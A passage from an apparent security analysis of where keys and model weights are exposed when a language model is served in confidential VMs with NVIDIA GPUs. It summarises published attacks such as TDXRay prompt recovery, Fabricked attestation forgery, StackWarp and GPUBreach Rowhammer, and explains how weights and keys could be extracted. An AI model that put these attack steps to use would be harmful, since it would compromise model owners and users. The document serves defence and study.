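| GSP | 6 | Two for commands and replies, two for memory transfers, two for reports of memory faults |
| SEC2, a security processor | 6 | One encryption key and one signing key each for applications, for kernel software and for wiping memory |
| Copy engines, which move bulk data | 32 | Four for each of eight engines: one per direction for applications, and one per direction for kernel software |

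SEC2's "signing" keys are symmetric too. The driver uses one to compute a short code over a command, and SEC2 recomputes the code to check whether the command was altered. The number of keys depends on the driver version. Older drivers used the same key for ordinary kernel commands and commands to wipe memory, while newer ones have two separate keys for wiping, one of which the driver does not yet use.

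Every session key has a copy in the CVM because both ends need the same key. NVIDIA's kernel driver derives all 44 and passes some to CUDA, the software through which applications use the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that CUDA fetches the application keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. The full set includes 18 such keys, and CUDA runs inside the application's own process, so up to 18 session keys may also be in the inference program's memory. An intruder who took over that program would not need control of the guest's kernel to find them.

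The researchers discovered this by loading a modified version of OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, and matching the keys that CUDA passed to it against the driver's list. Asad and Grunseid confirmed that the B200 also uses OpenSSL. They recorded 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption function while the GPU sent 8.25 GiB of data to the processor. Large transfers kept about 77% of one processor core busy with encryption or decryption. Because the session key is used so often, it would be hard to remove it from memory between uses.

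The session keys also exist before the attestation check finishes. Nertney and Mandakolathur put the key exchange first, then attestation, and then permission for CUDA programs to run, although Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases the keys only after attestation succeeds. Gu and colleagues support the first account, since they found that the exchange happens early in the GPU's start-up. The driver should therefore keep these keys secret from the moment it loads, even though no model or prompt has yet been sent over the link.

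### Old recordings and key replacement

A stolen session key could reveal the weights long after the server has erased the weights key. When the server loads the model, it encrypts the weights with a session key and places them in memory that the host can read. If a hostile host saved that ciphertext on day 1 and an accomplice copied the session key from the guest on day 20, the two could decrypt the weights, unless the driver had replaced the key in between. This attack follows from the design, but Gu and colleagues did not test it. Their conclusion that the copy-engine keys protect the weights is also partly an inference, because CUDA is closed-source.

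Replacing the session key and erasing the old one after loading would remove this risk. NVIDIA's link uses AES-GCM, an authenticated encryption method, with an *initialisation vector*, a 96-bit number that changes with each message so that identical data gives different ciphertext. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the key must be replaced when the possible values run out, that the software supports automatic replacement, and that users can change the default policy. But there are about $7.9 \times 10^{28}$ possible values, which would last about 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages per second. The software will therefore replace a key during serving only if a stricter policy requires it, and a customer who cares about old recordings should find out what that policy is.

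Some configurations may not allow a key rotation policy. NVIDIA says in its release notes for version 580 software that key rotation is "not currently supported" for Blackwell when each CVM has one GPU.

### How the GPU's identity key differs

The GPU's identity key and the attestation key it certifies never enter the CVM, so a copy of the CVM's memory would not contain them. Guest software can request an attestation report without receiving either private key. Gu and colleagues identify SEC2 as the only engine that appears able to use the identity key.

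The evidence for SEC2's role comes mainly from NVIDIA's patents. In a talk, NVIDIA instead attributed attestation to another security processor on the GPU. Both processors are in the trusted part of the chip, so the difference does not affect what guest software can read.

If session keys are stolen, the driver can replace them by running the handshake again. The identity key is burned into fuses and cannot be replaced, so if it were stolen, NVIDIA could only revoke its certificate. Verifiers that check for revocation would then reject that GPU.

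### What the host can see without a key

Gu and colleagues also examined the shared memory through which the CVM and GPU exchange data. They found that NVIDIA had encrypted the contents of most messages but left some of the information around them readable.

The channel for commands to the GSP encrypts commands and replies, but not the queue headers or a table of memory addresses. The first of the table's 129 entries is the table's own address, so a hostile host can find the table by checking whether each 4,096-byte page starts with that page's address. The table gives the queues' locations, and the queue headers show which messages are active. When a message takes up more than one slot, the number of slots can identify the type of command with high accuracy. The host can also change the pointers that mark the next message, which could cause commands to be skipped, repeated or reordered.

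The other findings were more limited:

- The researchers timed 4,394 memory transfers through the GSP. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so timing can reveal something about their size.
- The host can see a pointer that moves whenever the GPU logs a memory fault. Faults are rare, and the researchers consider the risk low.
- Some of SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals are unprotected. SEC2 checks the signatures on its commands, however, so it should reject any that the host has altered.
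- Commands to wipe GPU memory are signed but readable. The signals that report a finished wipe are unprotected because SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so the host could tamper with them.

None of these findings is a key leak, because the session keys are not in the shared memory and the readable fields do not reveal them. An attacker could still learn from the metadata what the server is doing, or disrupt its work by altering pointers or signals. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata as well.

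The study found no leak of weights or prompts in CUDA's own data path, which carries both, but it could not rule one out. The researchers could observe some of CUDA's calls to other software, but the main work happens in closed code.

### The weights in GPU memory

The server decrypts each block of model weights in the CVM's memory, where guest software can read it, and sends it to the GPU over the encrypted link. A copy engine then decrypts the block into the GPU's *compute protected region*, the part of GPU memory that the host cannot access, and the block stays there in plaintext.

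The decrypted weights have to stay in GPU memory because the GPU uses them for every token it generates. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that inference servers load the weights once and leave them there unchanged until the service stops. On the rented server, the weights key was in memory for ten minutes, while the weights are there for thirty days, about 4,300 times as long. Erasing the key stops an attacker from stealing it and decrypting other copies of the model, but it doesn't protect the copy in the GPU.

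On an H100, access controls protect that copy. They keep the host out and prevent the GPU's compute engines from writing the data to unprotected memory. A copy engine can move data out, but it encrypts the data first.

These controls do not protect the weights from the guest that owns the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that the CVM has full privileges to configure the GPU, so anyone who compromises the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection. An intruder with enough control could make the GPU send the weights back to the CVM, where the software would decrypt them as usual. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, transferring 100 gigabytes would take about ten seconds. Getting the weights out of the data centre would probably take longer, whereas a key is much smaller and therefore easier to get out.

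Unencrypted weights are also easy to interpret. Jain and colleagues explain that common inference software stores them in large continuous blocks, roughly in the order it loads them. An attacker with a raw copy of GPU memory can use this layout to find where each layer starts and rebuild the model. Their CloakLM software shuffles the weights and scatters them across physical memory to make a raw copy harder to interpret. They describe the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

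CloakLM would only partly help the rented server's owner, because its security depends on the host's operating system, which the owner does not trust. Authorised software also needs a map of the shuffled memory throughout serving. That map becomes another long-lived secret in the same place as the request key, and an intruder who can read it can undo the shuffling.

### Blackwell and later GPUs

Published sources agree that the H100 keeps the weights unencrypted in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory chips inside the GPU's package, but they disagree about its successors. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, adds HBM encryption. Jain and colleagues write that both Hopper and Blackwell control access to HBM but leave its contents in plaintext. Neither paper tested this on a Blackwell chip. When *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared, no cloud provider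 offered the B100 with confidential computing enabled.

NVIDIA's own statements do not settle the matter:

- The version 580 release notes say that, in the mode with one Blackwell GPU per CVM, traffic between the GPU and "external video memory DRAM" is encrypted. HBM sits inside the GPU's package, so the phrase may refer to cards with separate memory chips.
- Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption for Blackwell's links to the processor and to other GPUs. They say that GPU memory is protected but do not clearly say that HBM is encrypted.
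- For the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, NVIDIA says that it protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states". Access controls alone could fit that description.

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the rack encrypts data in transit on every bus, which leaves open whether data in HBM is encrypted.

Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much. This is plausible but not conclusive, because processors already encrypt a CVM's memory as they use it, and NVIDIA's release notes describe encrypted GPU memory traffic on at least some Blackwell hardware. Asad and Grunseid's benchmarks don't settle the question, because they measured speed and did not check any security property. Confidential mode barely slowed the B200's calculations, which could mean that HBM is unencrypted or that the encryption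 is fast. Their introduction describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but their more detailed list of what the mode encrypts covers only the links to the processor and between GPUs.

Until NVIDIA clearly documents whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their HBM, the model's owner should assume that the weights are stored there in plaintext. Encryption would mainly protect against an attacker who can read the memory chips directly. Gu and colleagues treat this attack as outside NVIDIA's threat model because opening the package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Encrypted HBM would not stop an intruder in the guest, since the GPU would decrypt the weights for any software allowed to use them.

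The difference between Hopper and Blackwell is clearer for traffic between GPUs. A model too large for one GPU has to be split across several, which exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Hopper leaves this traffic unencrypted in its eight-GPU mode, whereas Blackwell encrypts it. Encrypting it requires additional keys. If each of eight GPUs had the H100's 44 session keys, the CVM would hold 352 just for its own links to the GPUs.

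Newer hardware could eventually encrypt traffic between the processor and GPU, so CUDA would no longer need to encrypt each transfer in software. That could also reduce the number of session keys in guest memory. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used software encryption on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for encrypting the hardware link in February 2026.

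### Why a server signs answers with its own key

Users of the rented server may want proof that a particular answer came from the approved model. The server could request a hardware attestation report for every answer, but each report requires a call to the attestation hardware, so the overhead grows with the number of users and answers.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system for several people to query private data that they do not want to show each other. The prototype ran models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel TDX server with an H100. A single answer could need four signed statements, one for each of the following: the input, the model's output, a second model's check for leaked information, and any rewrite of the output.

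Their solution is to create a signing key in the TEE's memory and have the hardware attest it once. In the notation of the key-release exchange:

1. At start-up, the server hashes the model's weights and makes a signed statement $\sigma_M$ that contains the hash.
2. It creates a response-signing key pair $(pk_R, sk_R)$ and obtains a report, $\text{Attest}(pk_R)$, from the hardware.
3. For each answer $y$, it computes $h = \text{Hash}(\pi, \sigma_{in}, \sigma_M, y)$, where $\pi$ is the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and $\sigma_{in}$ is a signed statement about the user's input.
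4. It signs $h$ and the user's challenge with $sk_R$.

The user checks the hardware report on $pk_R$, then uses $pk_R$ to check the signature on the answer. The user also recomputes $h$. The owner has to publish in advance a hash of any parts the user is not allowed to see, such as a private system prompt.

Duddu and He describe signing with this key as having significantly less overhead than requesting a hardware report each time. But it adds a risk because $sk_R$ is in ordinary CVM memory. An intruder who copies $sk_R$ can produce false signatures anywhere, and the original hardware report will still attest to the key. If the hardware signed every answer, the intruder would have to stay on the server to obtain false signatures.

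The system also hashes the weights only once, at start-up. If an intruder later altered them in GPU memory, the server would keep signing statements that contained the original hash. These statements would have valid signatures but identify the wrong model, even though nobody had stolen the signing key.

Duddu and He also reduce the cost of attestation in a way that avoids this exposed key. The server collects several answers and combines their hashes in a *Merkle tree*, which summarises many values in a single hash. With four answers, whose hashes are $L_A$, $L_B$, $L_C$ and $L_D$, it computes

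$$\text{root} = \text{Hash}(\text{Hash}(L_A, L_B), \text{Hash}(L_C, L_D))$$

and asks the hardware to attest the root. The third user receives $L_C$, $L_D$ and $\text{Hash}(L_A, L_B)$, which are enough to recompute the root without seeing anyone else's answer. For 1,024 answers, each user would need only ten extra hashes. A server that relied on this method alone would not need to keep a signing key in guest memory. Users would have to wait for the batch to finish before they could verify their answers, so it suits some services better than others.

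### The chance that a random snapshot catches a key

Suppose an attacker can occasionally copy the server's readable memory but cannot choose when. If a key is present for a fraction $f$ of the time, one snapshot misses it with probability $1 - f$. If the snapshots are independent, all $n$ miss it with probability $(1 - f)^n$, so the chance of catching the key at least once is

$$p = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

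A server might keep its response-signing key in readable form only while using it. If it signs twice a second and needs the key for 50 milliseconds each time, the key is present for 100 milliseconds in every second, so $f = 0.1$. Ten snapshots then give $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A weights key that is present for ten seconds in thirty days has $f = 10/2{,}592{,}000$, and even a thousand snapshots would catch it only about 0.4% of the time. All the durations in this comparison are illustrative:

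| Key and pattern of use | $f$ | Snapshots | Chance of catching the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request key, always present | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Response-signing key, 50 ms twice a second | 0.1 | 10 | 65% |
| Weights key, 10 minutes in 30 days | 0.00023 | 1,000 | 21% |
| Weights key, 10 seconds in 30 days | 0.0000039 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

The signing key's 50-millisecond window is much shorter than the ten-second one, but the key is far easier to catch because its window recurs. Shortening each window helps against an attacker who gets only a few snapshots. If the server needed the signing key for 5 milliseconds each time instead of 50, ten snapshots would catch it about 10% of the time, but a thousand would still be almost certain to catch it.

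The formula also applies only if the snapshots are taken at independent, random times. An attacker who took one every ten seconds for thirty days would take 259,200 and be sure to catch a ten-second window. If the attacker took the same number at random times over those thirty days, the chance of catching the window would be about 63%.

More importantly, the formula assumes that the attacker cannot choose when to take a snapshot. The weights key is in memory just after the server starts, and the signing key is there whenever the server finishes an answer. An attacker who can restart the server, or send it a prompt and read its memory as it replies, might need only one snapshot.

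## How software can read a key during serving

An attacker can get a key out of the rented server without touching its memory chips. Bugs and careless settings inside the CVM can leak the key, because the memory controller decrypts everything the guest's own software reads. A hostile host cannot normally read the guest's memory, but it controls when the guest runs, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to get around this restriction by combining that control with side channels or firmware flaws.

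### Leaks from the server's own programs

The simplest leak occurs when a program returns more of its memory than it should. Heartbleed, a bug found in the OpenSSL library in 2014, let anyone who could connect to a server read up to 64 kilobytes of its memory at a time, sometimes including private keys. A similar bug in the rented server's connection software could reveal the request key. The CVM would not prevent this, because the program would read the key normally and send it over the network itself.

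*KingsGuard* (Allaqband, Deepanjali and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve published ways to leak data from TEEs. Nine exploit either memory corruption or a race between checking a value and using it. Most concern older TEEs that protect much less code than a CVM. A CVM contains a whole operating system, so it has more places for such bugs.

In one example, a small protected program derives a session key, encrypts some data, computes an authentication code and sends that code out. An attacker corrupts a return address, the value that tells a program where to continue when a function ends. The program then jumps back to an earlier function, which copies the session key into the outgoing buffer, and the program sends the buffer. All the instructions belong to the approved program, so its attestation measurement is still correct.

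KingsGuard is a processor design that would block this leak. It marks secret data and tracks everything computed from it. Marked data can leave the TEE only if the program has followed a sequence of steps its developer approved in advance. Otherwise the processor sends zeroes. On a prototype RISC-V processor, KingsGuard slowed programs by 5.69% on average and increased the hardware area by 10.8%. It does not stop timing side channels. The rented server's Intel or AMD processor does not include KingsGuard.

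Ordinary maintenance features can also copy a key into a file:

- **Logs.** A developer who records whole requests or settings while looking for a fault may record a key too. The server may then send the log to a monitoring service outside the CVM.
- **Crash dumps.** When a program fails, the operating system can save its memory to a file for engineers to study. The file includes any keys the program was holding.
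- **Swap files.** If memory runs short, the guest's operating system moves some of it to disk. The processor decrypts the data on the way, so the host can read it unless the guest encrypts its disk.
- **Snapshots.** If the host copies the CVM's memory, it gets ciphertext at best. If the guest saves its own memory, for example to hibernate, the file contains plaintext unless the guest encrypts it.

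These copies can outlast the key in memory. Suppose the rented server's loading program crashes at 09:05 and leaves a memory dump. The program restarts, finishes loading the model and overwrites the weights key at 09:10, but the dump still contains the key.

### Microsoft's stolen signing key

The theft of a Microsoft signing key shows how difficult it can be to find out afterwards where a key leaked. In May and June 2023, a China-based hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used the key, which dated from 2016, to forge access tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including US government departments. The case did not involve AI, but other systems trusted whatever the key signed, much as they trust the rented server's response-signing key.

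Microsoft said in September 2023 that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that a race condition had let the key into the crash dump, which should have left out sensitive data. Staff had then moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, and the group had later compromised an engineer's account with access to that environment. Microsoft called this the most probable route and said it had no logs of the theft itself.

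In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this account, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading theory was still that an operational error had let the key out of the signing environment and that the group had taken it from the debugging environment.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major security incidents, reported later that month that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft for taking months to correct its first explanation after admitting to the Board that it was inaccurate. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023.

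The crash dump is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. In progress reports on its Secure Future Initiative in September 2024 and April 2025, Microsoft said it had moved the generation, storage and automatic replacement of these keys to hardware security modules, which can sign data without exporting their keys. Microsoft also said it had moved the signing service for consumer accounts into confidential virtual machines (CVMs). These changes should prevent the host and most staff from accessing the keys. But if the service keeps a working copy of a key inside the CVM for speed, a bug or crash dump there could still expose it.

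### A hostile host can choose its moment

An outsider who exploits a memory bug gets whatever is in memory at the time. The host has more control. It can pause the guest and keep it paused because it schedules the CVM's virtual processors, delivers interrupts and manages the machine's memory.

Suppose the rented server has its response-signing key in readable form for only 5 milliseconds per answer. The host can temporarily block the page of memory that contains the signing code. When the guest reaches that page, the processor stops it and returns control to the host. The host lets the guest run a little further, then pauses it again while the key is in memory. The key can then stay there in readable form for minutes. The earlier calculation for random snapshots does not apply to this attacker, and reducing the window to 5 microseconds would add little protection.

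A host that has paused the guest still needs a way to observe the key. This was easy on AMD's first version of SEV. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) explains that this version encrypted the guest's memory but not its processor registers. SEV-SNP and TDX protect both, so a host that attacks them has to use indirect clues, such as which parts of memory the guest uses, or find a flaw that gives it direct access.

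In *single-stepping*, the host interrupts the guest after every instruction and checks for changes, which makes the clues much more precise. In the earlier calculation of $nP$, a host that counted the instructions between doublings could recover the digits of the secret $n$.

Intel has tried to prevent single-stepping on TDX, and researchers have twice found a way around its defence. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, in *TDXRay*, summarise what happened:

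1. Intel's first defence used timing to detect single-stepping, and then let the guest run a random number of instructions before the host regained control.
2. In 2024 researchers avoided detection by lowering the processor's clock frequency.
3. Intel replaced the timing check with one that counts the instructions the guest has executed.
4. In 2025 other researchers found that CVMs on the same processor core shared the state of the random number generator behind this defence. A host could use its own CVMs to learn that state, then time its interruptions of the victim. Intel has announced plans to fix this.

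The last attack took about 3.7 milliseconds per step. At that speed, a million instructions would take just over an hour. Users would notice the delay, and a program with a time limit could detect it. An attacker could still step through a short stretch of sensitive code.

SEV-Step is a published tool for single-stepping on SEV-SNP, and Schlüter and colleagues note that several attacks rely on it. According to Hornetz and colleagues, AMD explicitly excludes monitoring page accesses and page faults from the attacks that SEV-SNP is meant to stop.

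Cryptography programmers can defend keys on both platforms by writing *constant-time* code, which performs the same operations and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. The host can still step through this code, but the sequence of steps does not depend on the key. Most software in an AI server is not written this way.

### What memory accesses reveal about an AI server

TDXRay is a tool that records which parts of memory a TDX guest uses. Hornetz and colleagues built it from functions that an ordinary host already has, and it does not break the memory encryption.

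The tool first uses a TDX function that lets the host block ranges of guest memory, which hosts need for tasks such as moving a CVM to another machine. When the guest accesses a blocked page, it stops and the processor reports the page to the host. The host unblocks that page, keeps the others blocked and waits for the next stop. Repeating this gives the host an ordered list of the 4,096-byte pages the guest accessed.

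The host can then use the processor's cache to locate each of the guest's memory accesses to within 64 bytes. The host receives only zeroes when it tries to read the guest's private memory, but the time the read takes depends on whether the guest has recently used that address. On the three Intel processors tested, a read took about 350 clock cycles if the guest had not used the address. On the newest of them, it took over 150 cycles longer if the guest had read the address and up to twice as long if the guest had written to it. The researchers also found ways to get similar information without a timer.

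Researchers tested whether these traces could reveal a user's prompt. Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits the text into fragments and looks up a number for each. In the popular llama.cpp software, each fragment has its own place in a large table. A host that knows where "Hello" is stored can tell from the traces when somebody has typed it.

The attack needs some preparation. The host sends the server prompts of its own and watches which pages respond. For Llama 3.2 and its 128,256 fragments, this took about six hours, and the results were good until the server program restarted. After that, the host needed to watch a user's prompt only once:

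| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the real prompt, over 500 questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered perfectly | 287 | 316 |
| Invented user profiles with complete credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Invented user profiles with US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

For the questions, the researchers used another language model to separate the prompt from the rest of the trace. They recovered the profile details without this help.

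These tests ran small models on a CVM's single virtual processor. Running the model on a GPU would not prevent the attack, because tokenization normally takes place on the main processor. Encrypting the weights would not prevent it either, because the attacker only needs the list of fragments, which is public for most models. A server that handles many prompts at once might produce a trace that is harder to interpret, so the published success rates may not apply to it.

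The evidence on keys is much weaker. The researchers attacked an old implementation of the AES cipher that looks up values in tables. In the first round of encryption, it uses a byte of the input $p$ and a byte of the key $k$ to choose a table entry:

$$\text{entry} = p \oplus k$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the computer compares the two bytes bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. The table has 256 entries over 16 cache lines, with 16 entries in each. If the attacker knows $p$ and sees which line the guest used, they learn only the first four bits of $k$. For example, if $p$ starts with 0011 and the guest uses line 1001, then $k$ starts with 1010.

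Two of the methods gave the right answer in all 1,000 trials, and the faster one took 89 milliseconds. But the experiment recovered only part of the first byte of the key. OpenSSL also disables this implementation by default because it has known side channels. TDXRay therefore shows that a host can steal prompts from a realistic AI program, but not that it can steal the rented server's keys from well-written cryptographic code. An attacker who wants the request key only to read prompts may not need it.

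A software update can fix the tokenizer. Hornetz and colleagues tested a table that hides which entry the program reads. Lookups took 53 to 369 times as long but still only microseconds each, far less than a model needs to answer a short prompt. This protects one part of the program, but the underlying leak arises because the host manages memory and shares caches with the guest. Intel could offer an option to turn off the blocking function, but the researchers say that eliminating the cache leaks completely would require hardware changes. Intel's threat model for TDX excludes these side channels, so developers must deal with them.

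### Fabricked: a flaw that gives the host direct access

Fabricked is an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets the host read a guest's memory directly, so constant-time code is no defence. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported it to AMD in August 2025.

SEV-SNP relies on the *reverse map table*, which records who may use each page of memory. The processor checks this table before allowing an access. A small security processor on the same chip sets the table's secure starting values when the host turns on SEV-SNP.

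Fabricked prevents those values from arriving. AMD's chips consist of several parts connected by a network called Infinity Fabric. The machine's boot firmware sets up some of the routes through this network, even though AMD treats that firmware as untrusted because the machine's operator controls it. The attack has four stages:

1. The boot firmware should make two calls to the security processor near the end of start-up, one of which locks the routing settings. The attacker's firmware skips both, and the machine starts anyway.
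2. The host changes the routing so that the table's addresses appear to belong to a device that does not exist.
3. The security processor writes the starting values. The network sends them to the missing device, which means that they are lost.
4. SEV-SNP starts as if nothing had gone wrong, and the host restores the original routing. The table still contains whatever the host put there beforehand.

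The table also controls access to its own memory, so the host can leave itself permission to edit the table later. The trick works because the network checks device routes before memory routes when it handles the security processor's requests. It handles requests from the main processor cores correctly. Schlüter and colleagues could not determine whether this difference is a hardware bug.

#### Reading memory after attestation

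A CVM's owner can allow debugging, which lets the host use the security processor to decrypt the guest's memory. A production server does not allow debugging, and its attestation report shows that debugging is off. Researchers turned debugging on after the guest had completed attestation.

The setting is one bit in an encrypted page that the host should not be able to change. With control of the table, the host can overwrite the page but cannot read it. The host replaces the ciphertext block containing the bit with a different value, which decrypts to something unpredictable. The bit then has a 50% chance of being 1, and the host can try again if it isn't. The chance of failing $n$ times in a row is $1/2^n$, so the expected number of attempts is two. In 1,006 trials, the average was 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The longest trial took 21 attempts, and the guest could not detect any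 of the failures.

On the rented server, the host could wait for the broker to send the weights key at 09:00, then turn on debugging and read the key from memory. It could also read the request key, the response-signing key and the guest's copies of the session keys. Even if the weights key were in memory for less than 1.59 milliseconds, the host could turn on debugging beforehand and pause the guest while the key was there.

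#### Forging the report

The host can also obtain the weights key by making altered software pass attestation as the approved software. It starts the approved software in one CVM and copies that CVM's encrypted measurement. It then starts the altered software in another CVM and overwrites that CVM's measurement with the copy. When the altered software requests an attestation report, the security processor signs one that describes the approved software.

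A key broker would accept this false report and send the weights key to the attacker's program, just as it would for a report signed with a stolen attestation key. Here the attacker does not need to steal the attestation key, because the genuine hardware signs the report.

The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reported a 100% success rate for the whole exploit. In the Fabricked paper, "100% probability" refers to the forged reports. An attempt to turn on debugging succeeds only about half the time, but repeated attempts are nearly certain to succeed.

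#### The fix and its limits

AMD assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-54510. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the security processor's firmware failed to verify the lock on the routing settings. AMD released fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published the flaw in April 2026. The researchers tested only a Zen 5 processor, and AMD's description mentions only Zen 5 products, but AMD's list of fixes also covers Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors.

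AMD rated the severity at 5.9 out of 10, counting a serious loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality. This is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which the host could decrypt guest memory. A customer who relied on the rating alone would underestimate the danger to keys.

The operator installs the firmware and may be the attacker, so the model's owner has to check that the update is there. Attestation reports include the version of AMD's security firmware, and AMD lists the minimum value that shows the fix for each processor family (5 for the EPYC 9005 series). The researchers forged the software measurement but did not demonstrate a forged firmware version, so a key broker that enforces these minimums should refuse an unpatched server. A broker that checks only the signature and measurement would still release the key.

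Schlüter and colleagues warn that checking the lock alone is not enough, because malicious firmware could create overlapping routes before the lock takes effect. They recommend that the security processor also rebuild its map of the machine's memory after locking the settings. AMD does not explain in its bulletin whether it did this or changed the order in which the network checks its routes.

### Other flaws in SEV-SNP

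The host may still have other ways in after Fabricked is patched. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a second attack through Infinity Fabric. The host changes the addresses of devices inside the chip, such as the one that manages power, and makes the security processor write values that the attacker has chosen. AMD (2026) thanked the same three researchers in a May bulletin that listed further firmware fixes.

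*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), describes an attack that depends on simultaneous multithreading, a feature that lets two programs share one processor core. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that the host can change the guest's stack pointer, which marks where a program's temporary data is. Changing it can make the guest run the attacker's code. OffSeq's *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* adds that the attack can expose an RSA private key from one faulty signature.

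One faulty signature can be enough because of how RSA works. The public key contains $N = pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are secret primes. Anyone who finds $p$ can work out the private key. To save time, a computer often calculates a signature in two halves, one using $p$ and one using $q$. A correct signature $s$ on a message $m$ satisfies

$$s^e \equiv m \pmod{N}$$

where $e$ is a public number. If a fault spoils only the half that uses $q$, the equation remains true for $p$ but not for $q$. The difference $s^e - m$ is then a multiple of $p$ and not of $q$, so the greatest common divisor of $s^e - m$ and $N$ is $p$.

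With the toy values $N = 55$, $e = 3$ and $m = 2$, the correct signature is 18, because $18^3 = 5{,}832$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. If a fault produces 8 instead, then $8^3 - 2 = 510$, and the greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, but the calculation is still fast. OffSeq's summary does not describe StackWarp's exact method, but this standard attack fits the result. The attacker never reads the key from memory, so hiding or erasing it sooner would not help. The server can protect against this attack by checking each signature with the public key before sending it.

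The known flaws differ in how far the fixes have progressed:

| Flaw | What a hostile host can do | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-56161, a faulty check on processor microcode | Load malicious microcode and compromise a guest's confidentiality and integrity | Firmware update, which a guest can verify through its attestation report, according to AMD |
| StackWarp | Run code inside a guest | Microcode updates in 2025, with further firmware scheduled for April 2026, according to OffSeq |
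| Skyfall | Read data inside a guest | Microcode dated August 2026, with platform firmware planned for November, according to The Hacker News |
| Mior | Read and alter a guest's memory and forge its attestation report | Security firmware dated August 2026, with platform firmware planned for December, according to The Hacker News |

The exposure from each of these flaws should end once operators install the fixes and key brokers require them. Until then, a server may pass attestation while still vulnerable to a known attack. More flaws of this kind will probably appear, so the owner should be able to raise the broker's minimum firmware version quickly.

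Researchers have published fewer attacks of this sort on Intel's TDX, but they have also found TDX harder to study. Schlüter and colleagues could not test whether an equivalent of Fabricked works on TDX because Intel does not publish how its checks on memory routing work. They cite a review in which Google found no weakness from malicious boot firmware in TDX but complained about the lack of source code and specifications.

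### GPUBreach: keys in GPU memory

A program that performs cryptography on a GPU may store its keys in GPU memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) stole such keys from another program on the same GPU. Their attack uses *Rowhammer*, a weakness of memory chips. If a program accesses one row of memory cells quickly enough, electrical interference can change bits in the neighbouring row, even if the program has no permission to write there.

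The attackers targeted the GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. They placed one of their own table entries in a vulnerable part of memory and flipped one of its bits so that the entry pointed to another part of the page tables. Their program could then edit its own permissions and read or write all of the GPU's memory.

The victim used cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. During a key exchange, the private key was in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds. The attacker first scanned about 47 gigabytes of memory in less than five minutes and narrowed the search to around 100 pages. It then copied those pages repeatedly while the victim worked. It recovered the complete private key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges.

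A success rate of 4.4% can still be serious. If a server used the same private key for every exchange and the attacker had the same chance each time, the attacker would have a $1 - 0.956^{50}$, or about 89%, chance of catching the key within 50 exchanges. If the server made a new key for each exchange, the attacker would get about one key in 23, and each stolen key would unlock only its own exchange. The attackers also extracted a language model's weights from a running inference server, which didn't require timing the attack to a short window.

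The attack could spread from the GPU to the whole machine. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver uses values written by the GPU without checking them, and used one to gain full control of the operating system. The total time was under 20 seconds, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

The test GPU was an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. It was not in confidential mode, and its error-correcting code (ECC), which detects and repairs changed bits, was off. Two cloud providers offered these cards with ECC off by default, so the setting was realistic for that kind of GPU. The rented server differs in several ways:

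- **Memory type.** The H100 uses HBM instead, and Lin and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3. NVIDIA has warned that several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected.
- **Error correction.** The attack does not work with ECC on. The researchers expect ECC to make future attacks harder but not impossible, because other teams have defeated it on ordinary computer memory.
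- **Confidential mode.** The paper lists the effect of confidential computing as "Unknown". The type of memory allocation that the attack requires is available in that mode.
- **Who shares the GPU.** The A6000 switched between the attacker's program and the victim's. On the rented server, one CVM has the GPU to itself, so an attacker would first have to run a program inside that CVM.

GPUBreach shows that an attacker who can read GPU memory can read a key that is there for only 0.6 milliseconds. It is not evidence that an outsider can read keys from a confidential H100. The rented server can avoid exposing keys this way by doing its general cryptography on the main processor.

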